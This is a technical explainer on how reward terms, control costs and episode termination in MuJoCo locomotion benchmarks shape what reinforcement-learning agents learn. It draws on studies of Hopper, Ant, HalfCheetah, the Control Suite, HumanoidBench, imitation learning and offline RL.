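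*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) modified SAC so that a fall no longer ended the episode. The simulator put the robot back on its feet, and the algorithm treated this as an ordinary step, with more reward to come. On the MuJoCo Hopper, the default bonus of 1 lost almost all its effect, because the robot missed it only on the step when it fell. Hopper learned to dive forward, fall and start again. Diving was faster than hopping, so most runs earned more reward per step than standard SAC did. However, the return between falls stayed below 1,000, which is roughly what Hopper gets for standing still.

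Farrahi and Mahmood removed the bonus and penalized Hopper 500 points for each fall. With this change, the modified SAC performed as well as the standard version when they scored both with the original reward. The same approach worked for Walker2d with a penalty of 100, and for Ant and Humanoid with penalties of 50.

For comparison, in a standard episode with a discount factor of 0.99, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant each lose about 100 points in bonuses when they fall, and Humanoid loses about 500. Hopper therefore learned with five times its usual penalty for falling, and Humanoid with a tenth of its usual penalty. The comparison is rough because a fall in a standard episode also forfeits all future forward reward, while these robots could get up and earn more. Farrahi and Mahmood also report only one penalty per robot, so the range of penalties that would work is unknown. Still, SAC did about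 as well on Humanoid with a penalty of 50 points per fall as it did with the standard bonus of 5 per step.

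## Ant and HalfCheetah: what the control cost does

Ant's control cost can exceed its survival bonus, so a robot that hasn't learned to walk can raise its score by switching its motors off. HalfCheetah has a smaller control cost and no survival bonus, so a robot that does nothing gets zero reward.

### One formula, very different weights

An untrained agent often picks its commands roughly at random. If each command is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its average square is 1/3. Ant has eight motors and a control weight of 0.5, so random commands lose an average of 0.5 × 8/3, or about 1.33 points per step, which is more than the survival bonus of 1. Over 1,000 steps, an Ant that moved randomly without getting anywhere would score about −333, compared with about 1,000 for one that sent no commands.

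The table gives the same calculation for all five robots. The last column gives the speed at which the forward reward equals the highest control cost.

| Robot | Cost of random commands per step | Highest cost per step | Survival bonus per step | Speed that covers the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.33 | 4 | 1 | 4 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 0.2 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 m/s |
| Humanoid | 0.091 | 0.272 | 5 | 0.22 m/s |
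| Walker2d | 0.002 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 m/s |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 m/s |

Even a Humanoid that runs every motor at its limit loses only about 5% of its bonus.

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users who load their own robot into the Ant environment to start with a control cost weight of 0, rather than the default of 0.5, and increase it as needed. Its example, a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal, uses 0.001.

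### When moving beats doing nothing

Hopper and Humanoid have to learn to balance before they can collect their survival bonus by standing still, but Ant needs no skill to collect its bonus. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) gives the diameter of Ant's torso as 50 cm, so the torso's centre is 25 cm above the floor even when the robot lies flat. The healthy range starts at 20 cm, so an Ant that collapses or lies on its back keeps collecting the bonus. Its episode ends early only if its torso rises above 1 m or the simulation breaks down.

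A motionless Ant earns 1 point per step. An Ant that moves at v metres per second with commands a₁ to a₈ earns

1 + v − 0.5(a₁² + … + a₈²)

if one ignores the tiny contact cost, which bugs have set to zero in some versions. Moving is better when

v > 0.5(a₁² + … + a₈²)

The robot's forward reward exceeds the control cost only above a certain speed, which quadruples when the motor commands double. That speed is 0.25 m/s with every motor at a quarter of its strength, 1 m/s at half strength, and 4 m/s at full strength.

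The survival bonus cancels out of this comparison as long as the Ant's torso stays below 1 m. Mania and colleagues got their Humanoid to walk by removing the bonus, but removing it here would change nothing.

Whether standing still is a local optimum depends on how much speed weak commands produce. Let A be the square root of the sum of the squared commands, and suppose that speed is proportional to it, so v = kA. Moving then gains kA − 0.5A² per step, which is positive for any A between 0 and 2k. Even weak movements would raise the reward, and the agent could improve gradually. But if the feet stick to the floor until the motors push hard enough to lift a leg, weak commands lower the reward and produce no speed. The agent would then have to jump to a much stronger, well-coordinated movement before its reward improved.

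Exploration also increases the control cost. If an algorithm adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of Ant's commands, the noise alone adds about 4σ² per step, as long as few commands reach the limits. TD3's usual noise of 0.1 adds 0.04. PPO starts with a standard deviation near 1, and its noise adds about 2 points per step after the software clips the commands to the permitted range. Halving that noise raises the reward by over 1 point per step, as much as learning to walk at more than 1 m/s. PPO adjusts its noise during training, so it can easily raise its score early on by exploring less.

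### Do Ants really stop moving?

There is little published evidence that the MuJoCo Ant learns to stand still. Pagliuca and colleagues found that most runs of an evolution strategy settled into a still posture on four PyBullet robots, including the ant, but the reward in those runs included several other cost terms. Reda and colleagues also documented standing still, but in the walker.

The best experimental support for the mechanism comes from other robots. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control a walker, a quadruped and a pole on a cart. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a separate set of benchmarks that also runs on MuJoCo, but with the rewards made sparse. The walker, for example, received nothing until its usual reward, which lies between 0 and 1, passed 0.5. In one condition they also subtracted half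 the average squared command from the reward at every step.

With that penalty, ordinary policies failed to learn the sparse tasks. They made their commands smaller instead of exploring, and their returns converged to zero. Returns also converged to zero for policies that could choose only full forward, full reverse or off. Policies without the "off" option learned the tasks, because they could not lower the cost and kept moving.

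This shows that a squared-command penalty can stop an agent from exploring. But Ant's forward reward isn't sparse, since the robot earns reward from the first centimetre it moves forward, so this effect should be weaker there.

Results for the real Ant reward suggest that it leads to slow movement more than to stillness. In *FARL*, Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on this reward with three seeds and measured how far the robots travelled. The average distance was 62 m after 1 million training steps, 82 m after 5 million and 37 m after 10 million. Ant takes 20 steps per second, so each metre is worth 20 points of forward reward, however long the episode lasts. The 37 m are therefore worth 740 points, less than the 1,000 that a motionless Ant collects.

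The same body can go much further. In FARL, a language model designs the reward, the observations and the training settings, and the system's best Ant covered 346 m. That design rewarded forward motion and variation in commands across the motors, with no penalty on squared commands. Another FARL design kept a control cost. It gave a fixed reward whenever the robot exceeded 1 m/s with a default control cost below 0.9, and nothing for standing still. Robots trained with that design averaged 281 m.

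Both designs used SAC instead of PPO, so the gain can't be credited to the rewards alone. The algorithm clearly mattered, because among the 121 designs that Jin and colleagues trained for 1 million steps each during the main search, the best with SAC covered 273 m and the best with PPO only 7 m. In a separate test with parts of FARL switched off, three Ants finished within 40 cm of where they started, but they trained on machine-written rewards, and a robot can finish that close by thrashing in place as well as by standing still.

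Some researchers avoid the problem by rewarding only progress. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) sets Ant's control cost, contact cost and survival bonus to zero, so that any forward movement earns more than standing still. Lupu and colleagues built a physical Ant a third the size of the simulated robot and rewarded it only for its displacement in the required direction. It learned to walk in about an hour with either SAC or SARSA(λ), a much simpler algorithm.

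The physical robot shows that an Ant-like body can learn without a survival bonus or a control cost. This may not hold for the simulated Ant's reward, because the physical robot's actions are joint angles instead of torques and it is much heavier for its size. It weighs 1.2 kg, while the simulated Ant weighs 0.91 kg and is three times as large.

### HalfCheetah on its back

HalfCheetah's reward at each step is its speed minus a control cost of at most 0.6, and its episodes never end early. Its return is therefore almost a direct measure of speed, though it contains no information about posture. A score of 5,000 means an average speed between 5.0 and 5.6 m/s, whereas the corresponding range for a full Ant episode is 4 m/s wide.

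Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, showed a HalfCheetah that travelled while lying on its back. It had trained with an algorithm called Normalized Advantage Function. Irpan offered a guess about how this happened:

1. Random exploration showed that falling forward earned more than standing still, so the robot learned to fall forward every time.
2. From there, one large burst of force produced a backflip and a little more reward.
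3. Once the robot backflipped consistently, it was easier to learn to move along on its back than to get up and run.

He did not test this sequence, but each stage earns more than the one before, which is enough for a learning algorithm to follow it. Unlike Hopper and Walker2d, HalfCheetah does not end the episode when the robot falls, so the robot can keep earning reward on the floor.

Irpan argued that the robot slid on its back because it was stuck in a poor local optimum, not because the reward favoured sliding. He distinguished this from reward hacking, in which an unintended solution scores higher than the intended one. Running on its feet would have earned the robot more, but it did not learn to do so. An agent rewarded only for speed can therefore end up on its back even when good running would earn the highest reward.

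Ending the episode when the robot turns over would rule out this gait, but it could make early exploration harder. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) tried a compromise for Ant, ending an episode only after the robot had been upside down for one second, which left it time to recover. The paper left HalfCheetah without such a rule.

### Why small penalties allow full-power commands

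The Farama Foundation's documentation describes HalfCheetah's control cost as a penalty on actions that are too large. How much such a penalty reduces them depends on its weight. Seyde and colleagues used optimal control theory to explain this general pattern.

Take a single motor with command a, and let k be the gain in future reward from each extra unit of command at that moment. In the systems they analyse, motion responds linearly to the command over a very short time, so the best command maximizes ka minus its cost. The answer depends on the kind of cost:

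- With no cost, the motor should always run at full strength, in the direction given by the sign of k. Engineers call this bang-bang control.
- With a cost of |a|, it should run at full strength when k is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise stay off.
- With a cost of wa², the best command is k/(2w), up to the motor's limit.

The third case shows the effect of the different benchmark weights. Ant's motors should reach full strength only when k is at least 1, while the threshold is 0.2 for HalfCheetah, 0.08 for Humanoid, and 0.002 for Hopper and Walker2d. Almost any useful push in Hopper therefore justifies full power. The theory assumes continuous time and no randomness, so these thresholds are a guide to the incentives, not a prediction of what a trained policy does.

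Seyde and colleagues tested the idea by training policies that could choose only the two extreme commands for each motor, using four algorithms that included PPO and SAC. On most Control Suite tasks, these policies scored about as well as ordinary ones, which can choose any command. The ordinary policies also tended to learn extreme commands, especially on the walker and the quadruped, whose standard rewards contain no action penalty.

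They then added two penalties to these two robots, one on squared commands and one on the change between consecutive commands. The commands became smaller and smoother, as intended. But the gaits were only slightly more robust to faulty sensors and delays, and the quadruped scored lower on its original reward.

### Squared commands are not energy

The control cost is a poor measure of the energy that goes into movement because it leaves out joint speed. A motor's mechanical power is its torque times the speed at which the joint turns. A leg that pushes hard against the floor without moving does no mechanical work but incurs the full control cost, while a joint that spins fast under a small torque does a lot of work and incurs little. The squared command is closer to a measure of an electric motor's heat losses, which grow roughly with the square of its torque.

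Other versions of Ant penalize the two quantities separately. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) includes the reward code for Isaac Gym, Nvidia's simulator. That code has one penalty for squared commands and another, called electricity cost, for the absolute value of the product of each command and its joint's velocity. Each penalty has its own weight, so a designer can discourage strain and wasted motion independently.

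Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested what an energy penalty does to the way a robot walks. They used PPO to train a simulated model of the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot with 12 motors, and then ran the learned policies on the real machine. At each step, the reward was

−20|v − v*| − (sideways speed)² − (turning speed)² − 0.04 × power + 20v*

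where v is the forward speed, v* is the target speed, and the power is torque times joint velocity, summed over the motors. The last term is a survival bonus, and its size is well chosen. A robot that stands still loses 20v* for missing the target and gets 20v* back, so it earns exactly zero. A robot that reaches the target earns 20v* minus the energy penalty.

The robot still learned to stand first. Around epoch 500 of 15,000, it stood still and used very little energy, and after that it began to move.

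The robot learned to walk at a target speed of 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s, though nobody had programmed those gaits. In simulation, Fu and colleagues compared its energy use per metre, a measure closely related to the cost of transport, with that of a conventional controller that follows a fixed sequence of footfalls. The learned gaits used 65% less energy at the lowest speed, 47% less at the middle one and 3% less at the highest.

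Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet at a high frequency, which could burn out real motors. With it, torques, joint speeds and foot slip all fell during training, although the reward had no separate penalties for them. The experiments did not include training the same robot with a squared-command penalty instead, which would directly test whether the benchmarks' control cost could improve the gait as much.

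The energy term wasn't enough by itself, either. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unnatural and unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only when the robot trained on slightly uneven terrain. Fu and colleagues also tried to train one policy for the whole range of speeds. It learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. They got all three gaits into one policy by first having it imitate the three separately trained policies.

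## Hopper in two benchmark suites

The DeepMind Control Suite also has a one-legged robot called Hopper, and the goal is again to hop forward. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran the same algorithms on this robot and on the Gym version. Two algorithms that did at least as well as SAC on the Gym Hopper earned no reward on the DeepMind Hopper, where SAC made some progress.

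### Two robots with one name

The Control Suite's Hopper has an extra link in its torso and a fourth motor to move it. The two versions also differ in how they reward the robot, where it starts and what happens when it falls.

| | Gym Hopper | Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | 3 | 4 |
| Reward per step | speed plus survival bonus, minus a tiny control cost | a height term multiplied by a speed term |
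| Range of the reward | no upper limit | 0 to 1 |
| Starting pose | upright, with small random variations | random |
| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode continues, with no reward while the robot is down |

Gymnasium's Hopper starts upright, with its torso at a height of 1.25 m. The Control Suite's Hopper may have to get up before it can hop. If it falls at step 50 and can't get up again, it spends the remaining 950 steps on the floor and earns nothing. In Gymnasium, the same fall ends the episode, and the next one starts with the robot upright again. An untrained agent therefore gets far more experience near an upright pose in Gymnasium. Voelcker and colleagues describe the Control Suite's reward as effectively sparser for this reason.

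### Rewards between 0 and 1

Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) wanted learning curves in *DeepMind Control Suite* to be comparable across tasks. In all but one task, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and about 1 when the robot is at or near its goal. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000. The walking and running tasks have no terminal states, and the software marks an episode that reaches the step limit as truncated.

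Most of these rewards use a function called tolerance. It returns 1 when a quantity such as height or speed is inside a target range, and less when it is outside. The designer chooses a margin m, the value q that the function should have at that distance from the range, and the shape of the decline. For a quantity at distance d from the range, two of the available shapes are

linear: 1 − (1 − q)d/m, or 0 if that is negative

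Gaussian: q^((d/m)²)

A copy of the function in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, from the robot simulation library ManiSkill, defaults to the Gaussian shape and a q of 0.1. For a target speed of at least 10 m/s, a linear decline with a margin of 10 and a q of 0 gives v/10 for any speed v between 0 and 10 m/s.

If a posture score and a speed score each range from 0 to 1, both their average and their product stay in that range, but they reward different behaviour. The average gives 0.5 both to a robot that stands upright without moving and to one that slides along the floor at full speed, while the product gives both robots 0. The product also makes the gain from extra speed proportional to the posture score, so a robot with a posture score of 0.5 gains half as much from speeding up as one with a score of 1.

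The disadvantage of multiplying s and u is that a policy gets very little feedback early in training. If both are 0.1, raising s to 0.2 adds 0.05 to their average but only 0.01 to their product.

The rewards for some Control Suite tasks don't depend on posture. The cheetah's reward is its forward speed divided by 10, capped at 1, so a cheetah that slid along on its back, like the one Irpan showed, would still earn reward. The humanoid may run backwards or sideways. Tassa and colleagues considered this freedom useful because it makes local optima easier to explore, whereas Recht had presented similar gaits as a weakness of the Gym reward.

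Tassa and colleagues also knew that learning algorithms are good at exploiting flaws in a simulation. They ran a variety of algorithms on every task and revised the design until the physics was stable and at least one algorithm could solve the task. The benchmark set excludes tasks that no algorithm had solved.

### What standing still earns

A plain product pays nothing for standing still if its speed term is zero at rest, but designers can soften it. One example comes from a set of stick-figure tasks built on dm_control, the software behind the Control Suite. The reward for one of its flipping tasks is

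posture × (5 × movement + 1)/6

A stick figure that stands upright without moving earns a sixth of the maximum, or about 167 points over 1,000 steps. The Control Suite's walker-run and humanoid-run tasks appear to use the same rule, so standing still would earn about 167 points in each. Hopper-hop appears to use a plain product, so standing still would earn nothing there.

This sixth works much like a survival bonus. Suppose that the movement term rises evenly from 0 at rest to 1 at a target speed V. An upright robot moving at speed v then earns

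1/6 + 5v/(6V)

per step, and the two parts are equal at v = V/5. For a target of 8 m/s, that is 1.6 m/s, and for humanoid-run's target of 10 m/s it is 2 m/s. The corresponding speeds in Gym are 1 m/s for Walker2d and 4 m/s for Humanoid. So the softened product doesn't always pay less for standing, relative to moving, than Gym's sum does. The big improvement is that a reader can recognize a score of 167 out of 1,000 as poor, which is much harder with a score of 5,000 that has no upper limit.

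Copies of these tasks can pay very different amounts. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* describes itself as an adaptation of the Control Suite's humanoid file. In its walking task, the reward is the average of a constant 1 and a product of posture, effort and speed terms, so standing still earns about 500 points out of 1,000. Its running task uses

0.1 × (5 + 1.25v − 0.1 × the sum of the squared commands)

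This reward is Gym's Humanoid reward divided by ten, without the contact cost. Standing still again earns about 500 points, and the return has no upper limit. Both tasks also end the episode when the robot falls. The file still contains commented-out versions that multiply all the terms, with a note that they need more testing.

### Thirty seeds on each Hopper

Voelcker and colleagues chose four algorithms that their inventors had originally tested on Gym:

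- SAC learns directly from the robot's experience, without building a model of how the robot moves.
- MBPO (model-based policy optimization) learns such a model and uses it to generate extra experience for training.
- ALM (aligned latent models) compresses the observations, and trains the compression, a predictive model and the policy towards a single objective.
- DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") ignores the task's reward and tries to learn a set of skills that are easy to tell apart.

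The three reward-based algorithms were trained on both Hoppers and on a modified Gym Hopper whose episodes did not end when it fell. The results are averages over 30 seeds.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym without termination | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | solves the task | about the same | struggles |
| MBPO | matches or beats SAC | struggles | no reward |
| ALM | matches or beats SAC | about the same | no reward |

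The Control Suite results suggest that learning a model hurts performance on Hopper, while the Gym results suggest that it helps or at least does no harm. With 30 seeds, a few unlucky runs can't plausibly explain the Control Suite results.

MBPO and ALM both use SAC to choose actions, yet they failed on a task where SAC alone earned some reward. The learned models could be the cause, but so could other differences between the programs, because each algorithm came from a separate code base. Learning a model doesn't always hurt performance, since TD-MPC2, which plans its actions with a learned model, performs well on the Control Suite Hopper.

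Termination cannot account for the whole gap, because ALM scored about the same on Gym Hopper with and without it, yet earned no reward on the Control Suite's Hopper. The loss of termination may well explain part of the gap for MBPO, since removing it from Gym Hopper was enough on its own to cause problems.

### Skills that become poses

DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict which skill the robot is performing, based on the states it visits. The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator is correct. In the original experiments with the Gym Hopper, this produced a variety of hops and other movements without any reward for moving.

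Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite Hopper with 20 skills. The robot learned to fold itself into different positions and hold them. In nearly all of the eight skills they show, it stopped moving after the first 50 to 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

Lying on the floor in a fixed pose is a sensible solution under DIAYN, because the pose is easy to recognize and the robot can collect the discriminator's reward at every step. On the Gym Hopper, most such poses would end the episode. DIAYN's reward is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the robot loses future reward if the episode ends early. It therefore has a reason to stay upright even without a survival bonus.

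The evidence here is weaker than for the other algorithms. The researchers took the poses from one training run of their own implementation of DIAYN and compared them with the original published results, so some of the difference could come from differences between the two implementations. But the explanation is convincing, and it means termination can determine what an algorithm learns even when the algorithm is never trained on the benchmark's reward.

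### What the comparison cannot separate

The Gym and Control Suite versions of Hopper differ in their reward formula, termination rule and body. These differences allow eight combinations, of which Voelcker and colleagues tested three. None of the three paired Gym's body with a reward that multiplies its terms, or the Control Suite's body with a reward that adds them, so the results can't show how much of the gap between the two Hoppers comes from multiplying the terms.

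The starting pose and the size of the reward also differ. A Gym Hopper at the solved threshold receives 3.8 points per step, while the Control Suite gives at most 1. SAC balances reward against a bonus for varied actions, so a change in scale can affect how much it explores. Voelcker and colleagues took their settings from the original papers or standard implementations and used the same ones for both robots. They report that moderate tuning did not fix the poor performance of MBPO or ALM on the Control Suite, though a more thorough search might have.

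Voelcker and colleagues answer that these differences shouldn't matter so much. They argue that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives, because otherwise it is unclear what the benchmark represents. This is a strong argument against treating a Hopper score as evidence of a general ability to control legged robots. It is less useful for choosing between the two reward designs, since either environment could be the unrepresentative one.

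The Control Suite Hopper remained difficult for newer algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues cite three papers from 2023 and 2024, including the TD-MPC2 paper, and put the best scores at roughly 500 out of 1,000. A perfect score is probably impossible because the robot starts in a random pose and needs time to get up and gain speed, but that shouldn't take half the episode.

If the speed term rises linearly from zero, a score of 500 could mean hopping at half the target speed for the whole episode or at the target speed for half of it. MotrixLab's *Single-Leg Hopping Robot*, the documentation for another copy of the task, gives the target as 2.0, presumably in metres per second. A robot hopping at half that speed would average 1 m/s, well below the 2.8 m/s that a Gym Hopper needs to reach its threshold over a full episode. Speed and falls therefore need to be recorded separately from the score,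 even when the score is bounded.

### HumanoidBench multiplies terms and ends episodes

Later designers have combined features of both suites. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, built 27 tasks around a simulated Unitree H1, a full-size commercial humanoid, with two dexterous hands attached. The robot has 61 motors in this form. For walking, the reward at each step is

head height × upright torso × effort × speed

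where each factor is at most 1. The speed factor reaches 1 at 1 m/s, or at 5 m/s in the running task. The episode ends if the robot's pelvis drops below 0.2 m, so staying up still pays, without a separate survival bonus.

The effort factor ranges from 0.8 to 1, which means that heavy motor use can reduce the reward by a fifth at most. It also can't make the reward negative. An Ant that thrashes without moving forward can lose more than its survival bonus, but a robot trained on this walking reward always earns at least zero, so it never gains by ending an episode early. (Some of the other tasks do subtract penalties. In one where the robot pushes a box across a table, for example, it loses reward for the box's distance from its destination.)

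A motionless robot's reward depends on q, a setting that the printed formula does not specify. At rest, the robot is exactly one margin below the target speed, so its speed factor equals q. With the default q of 0.1, standing perfectly would earn about 100 points out of 1,000, and with a q of 0 it would earn nothing.

Sferrazza and colleagues add some reward terms together rather than multiplying them all. In a task where the robot has to walk between thin poles, half of the reward comes from standing stably and half from speed, so a robot that stands still and touches nothing can collect at least 500 points out of 1,000. In another task, where the robot has to touch a point with its left hand, it earns up to 5 points per step for keeping its pelvis upright, 5 more when the hand is within a metre of the point, and another 10 within 5 cm. Standing upright without reaching for anything can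 earn 5,000 points, the same as on Gym's Humanoid, although a robot that succeeds at the task can earn up to four times as much.

Four standard algorithms, including SAC and TD-MPC2, stayed below the success threshold on most HumanoidBench tasks. Sferrazza and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large number of joints and motors. Multiplying the reward terms together might add to the difficulty, since a robot that can't yet stand gets almost no reward for its other movements.

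*TDMPBC* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this dependence on posture. It contrasts HumanoidBench with Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning software, which adds its posture terms to the reward but gives them a very high weight. On HumanoidBench's running task, it compares a policy after 100,000 training steps with one after 300,000. Their posture scores were fairly similar, but their average returns were 22.3 and 271.4. The paper attributes this gap to small differences in staying upright that accumulate over an episode. The return also depends on speed, so better running could account for part of the increase.

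Zhuang and colleagues used this link between posture and return to improve TD-MPC2. Their version also imitates its own past episodes, giving more weight to those with high returns. After 2 million steps it could complete 8 of 14 locomotion tasks, compared with 1 for the original. They acknowledge that imitation can trap a robot in a local optimum, but consider an upright posture a good one because most of the tasks require it. The same method could be riskier on Gym's Humanoid, where the best early episodes may be ones in which the robot earns 5,000 points by standing still.

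## High scores from wrong or constant rewards

An agent can score well on Hopper and Walker2d even if its training reward carries no information about moving forward. Researchers have found this in imitation learning and in learning from recorded data, where the agent often trains on a substitute reward and the benchmark's own reward is used only to score the finished policy. A high score can therefore make an uninformative substitute look good.

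### A classifier whose reward is always positive

In adversarial imitation learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert instead of a reward formula. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined two common ways to turn D into a reward:

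−log(1 − D), which is always positive

log D, which is always negative

Both formulas rise with D, so both favour steps that resemble the expert's. But when an episode can end early, the positive formula acts as a hidden survival bonus, while the negative one gives the agent a reason to end the episode.

To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every step. The positive formula then gives a constant reward of 0.69, without using demonstrations or training the discriminator. A Hopper trained on this constant reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions, although the researchers had made copying harder by keeping only every twentieth step of the recordings. A Hopper that balances in place for a full episode also earns about 1,000, so this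 one may only have learned to stand. The paper doesn't report its speed.

The hidden bonus does harm when the task is to finish quickly. In an example from the same paper, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another agent goes from state 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour.

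A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained agent from the expert, so D is low and the reward is negative. Agents then often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator learns a reward r_end for it. From the last step T onwards, the agent's return is

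r_T + γr_end + γ²r_end + … = r_T + γr_end/(1 − γ)

instead of r_T alone. If the expert rarely falls, the end state appears mostly in the agent's data and gets a low reward. If the expert ends episodes by succeeding, it gets a higher one. A constant discriminator would now give the same reward before and after a fall, so the hidden bonus would disappear. On tasks where a simulated arm had to reach or push a block, an agent with the positive formula and no correction failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while the corrected algorithm learned quickly.

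*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a recent case of this problem in robot-arm tasks that end on success, where agents with positive learned rewards keep collecting them and never finish. The paper's remedy is to subtract the highest possible reward from every step, which makes all rewards negative. This suits a task with a goal, but on Hopper it would encourage the robot to fall.

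### What the end of an episode gives away

Even after the bias is corrected, the environment still gives algorithms information about the task. For example, whoever wrote the rule that ends Hopper's episode after a fall knew that falling was bad. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, this makes such tests deeply misleading. In some simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, an algorithm only has to learn whether the reward is positive or negative. On this view, the correction by Kostrikov and colleagues only lets all algorithms exploit the information equally.

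The library therefore stops with an error by default if a user trains one of its reward-learning algorithms on variable-length episodes. It recommends fixed-length tasks, such as HalfCheetah, and a companion project called seals offers fixed-length versions of many MuJoCo tasks.

Not every constant reward produces high scores in practice. Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, tried several constant rewards on tasks with camera images and could not reproduce the effect. The agent did learn to solve mazes that ended on success when it received negative rewards from a discriminator trained without any expert data. This approach failed in a maze with lava, where an episode could end in success or failure and neither positive nor negative rewards were right for both outcomes.

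### Wrong rewards on recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset of recorded steps and cannot try actions itself. The popular D4RL collection has datasets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, recorded from policies of varying skill. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They trained five offline algorithms on the altered data and scored the resulting policies with the true reward.

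The table gives results for one of these algorithms, ATAC (adversarially trained actor critic), averaged over ten seeds. On D4RL's scale, a score of 0 is about the level of random actions and 100 is about the level of an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "random" data from an untrained one, and "medium-replay" data from many stages of training. "Medium-expert" data combine data from a partly trained policy and a fully trained one.

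| Dataset | Recorded data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

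On the medium and random Hopper data, all three wrong rewards beat the true one. On Walker2d they did somewhat worse than the true reward but clearly better than the recorded policy. The HalfCheetah results look more like what one would expect, with little or no gain over the data. (On HalfCheetah data from an expert alone, every reward gave a score between 92 and 94, since there was only good running to copy.)

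Li and colleagues also report episode lengths, so the Hoppers' speeds can be calculated. On D4RL's scale for Hopper, a score of 0 corresponds to a return of about −20, and 100 to about 3,234.

| Hopper data and training reward | Return | Steps per episode | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, recorded policy | 1,421 | 457 | 2.1 m/s |
| Medium, true reward | 2,740 | 808 | 2.4 m/s |
| Medium, zero reward | 3,039 | 1,000 | 2.0 m/s |
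| Medium, negated reward | 2,958 | 998 | 2.0 m/s |
| Random, true reward | 162 | 79 | 1.0 m/s |
| Random, negated reward | 972 | 959 | 0.01 m/s |

With the medium data, the agents trained on wrong rewards hopped at about the speed of the recorded policy and scored higher because they hardly ever fell. The true reward produced a faster robot that fell sooner. With the random data, the negated reward produced a Hopper that stood still and scored six times as many points as the one trained on the true reward.

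Another algorithm, PSPI, did the same on the medium-replay data. With the negated reward, its Hoppers stayed up for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, or about 990 points, which is what standing still earns. This makes sense because the negated reward penalizes speed, so a robot that has to stay up loses the least reward by standing still.

### Why caution keeps the robot upright

An offline algorithm cannot find out what follows an action that is missing from its data. If it overestimates the value of such an action, the policy may choose that action and fail. Many offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, meaning they give low value estimates to anything the data do not cover.

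Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 0 if the data cover action a in state s, and 1 if they do not. Among the policies that satisfy

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ 0

the algorithm then looks for the one with the highest discounted return, based on whatever rewards the data contain. Hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so a path that leads to a fall also leads out of the data. Only policies that stay up satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

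Whether an agent trained on a wrong or constant reward scores well depends on the data. In most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets, longer episodes have higher returns, so a policy that stays within the data for long tends to be a good one. The medium-replay data contain many ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so the agent needs the true reward to choose between them. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate which ones have higher returns.

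Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every Hopper and Walker2d episode that ended in a fall. Otherwise the data would have included fallen states, and the robot could have satisfied the constraint by falling. To measure the effect of the deletion, they also trained on the true reward with the same steps removed. ATAC's score on the medium Hopper data barely changed, from 84.8 to 88.1, but on the random data it rose from 5.6 to 18.8. Much of the wrong rewards' advantage on the random data therefore came from the deletion.

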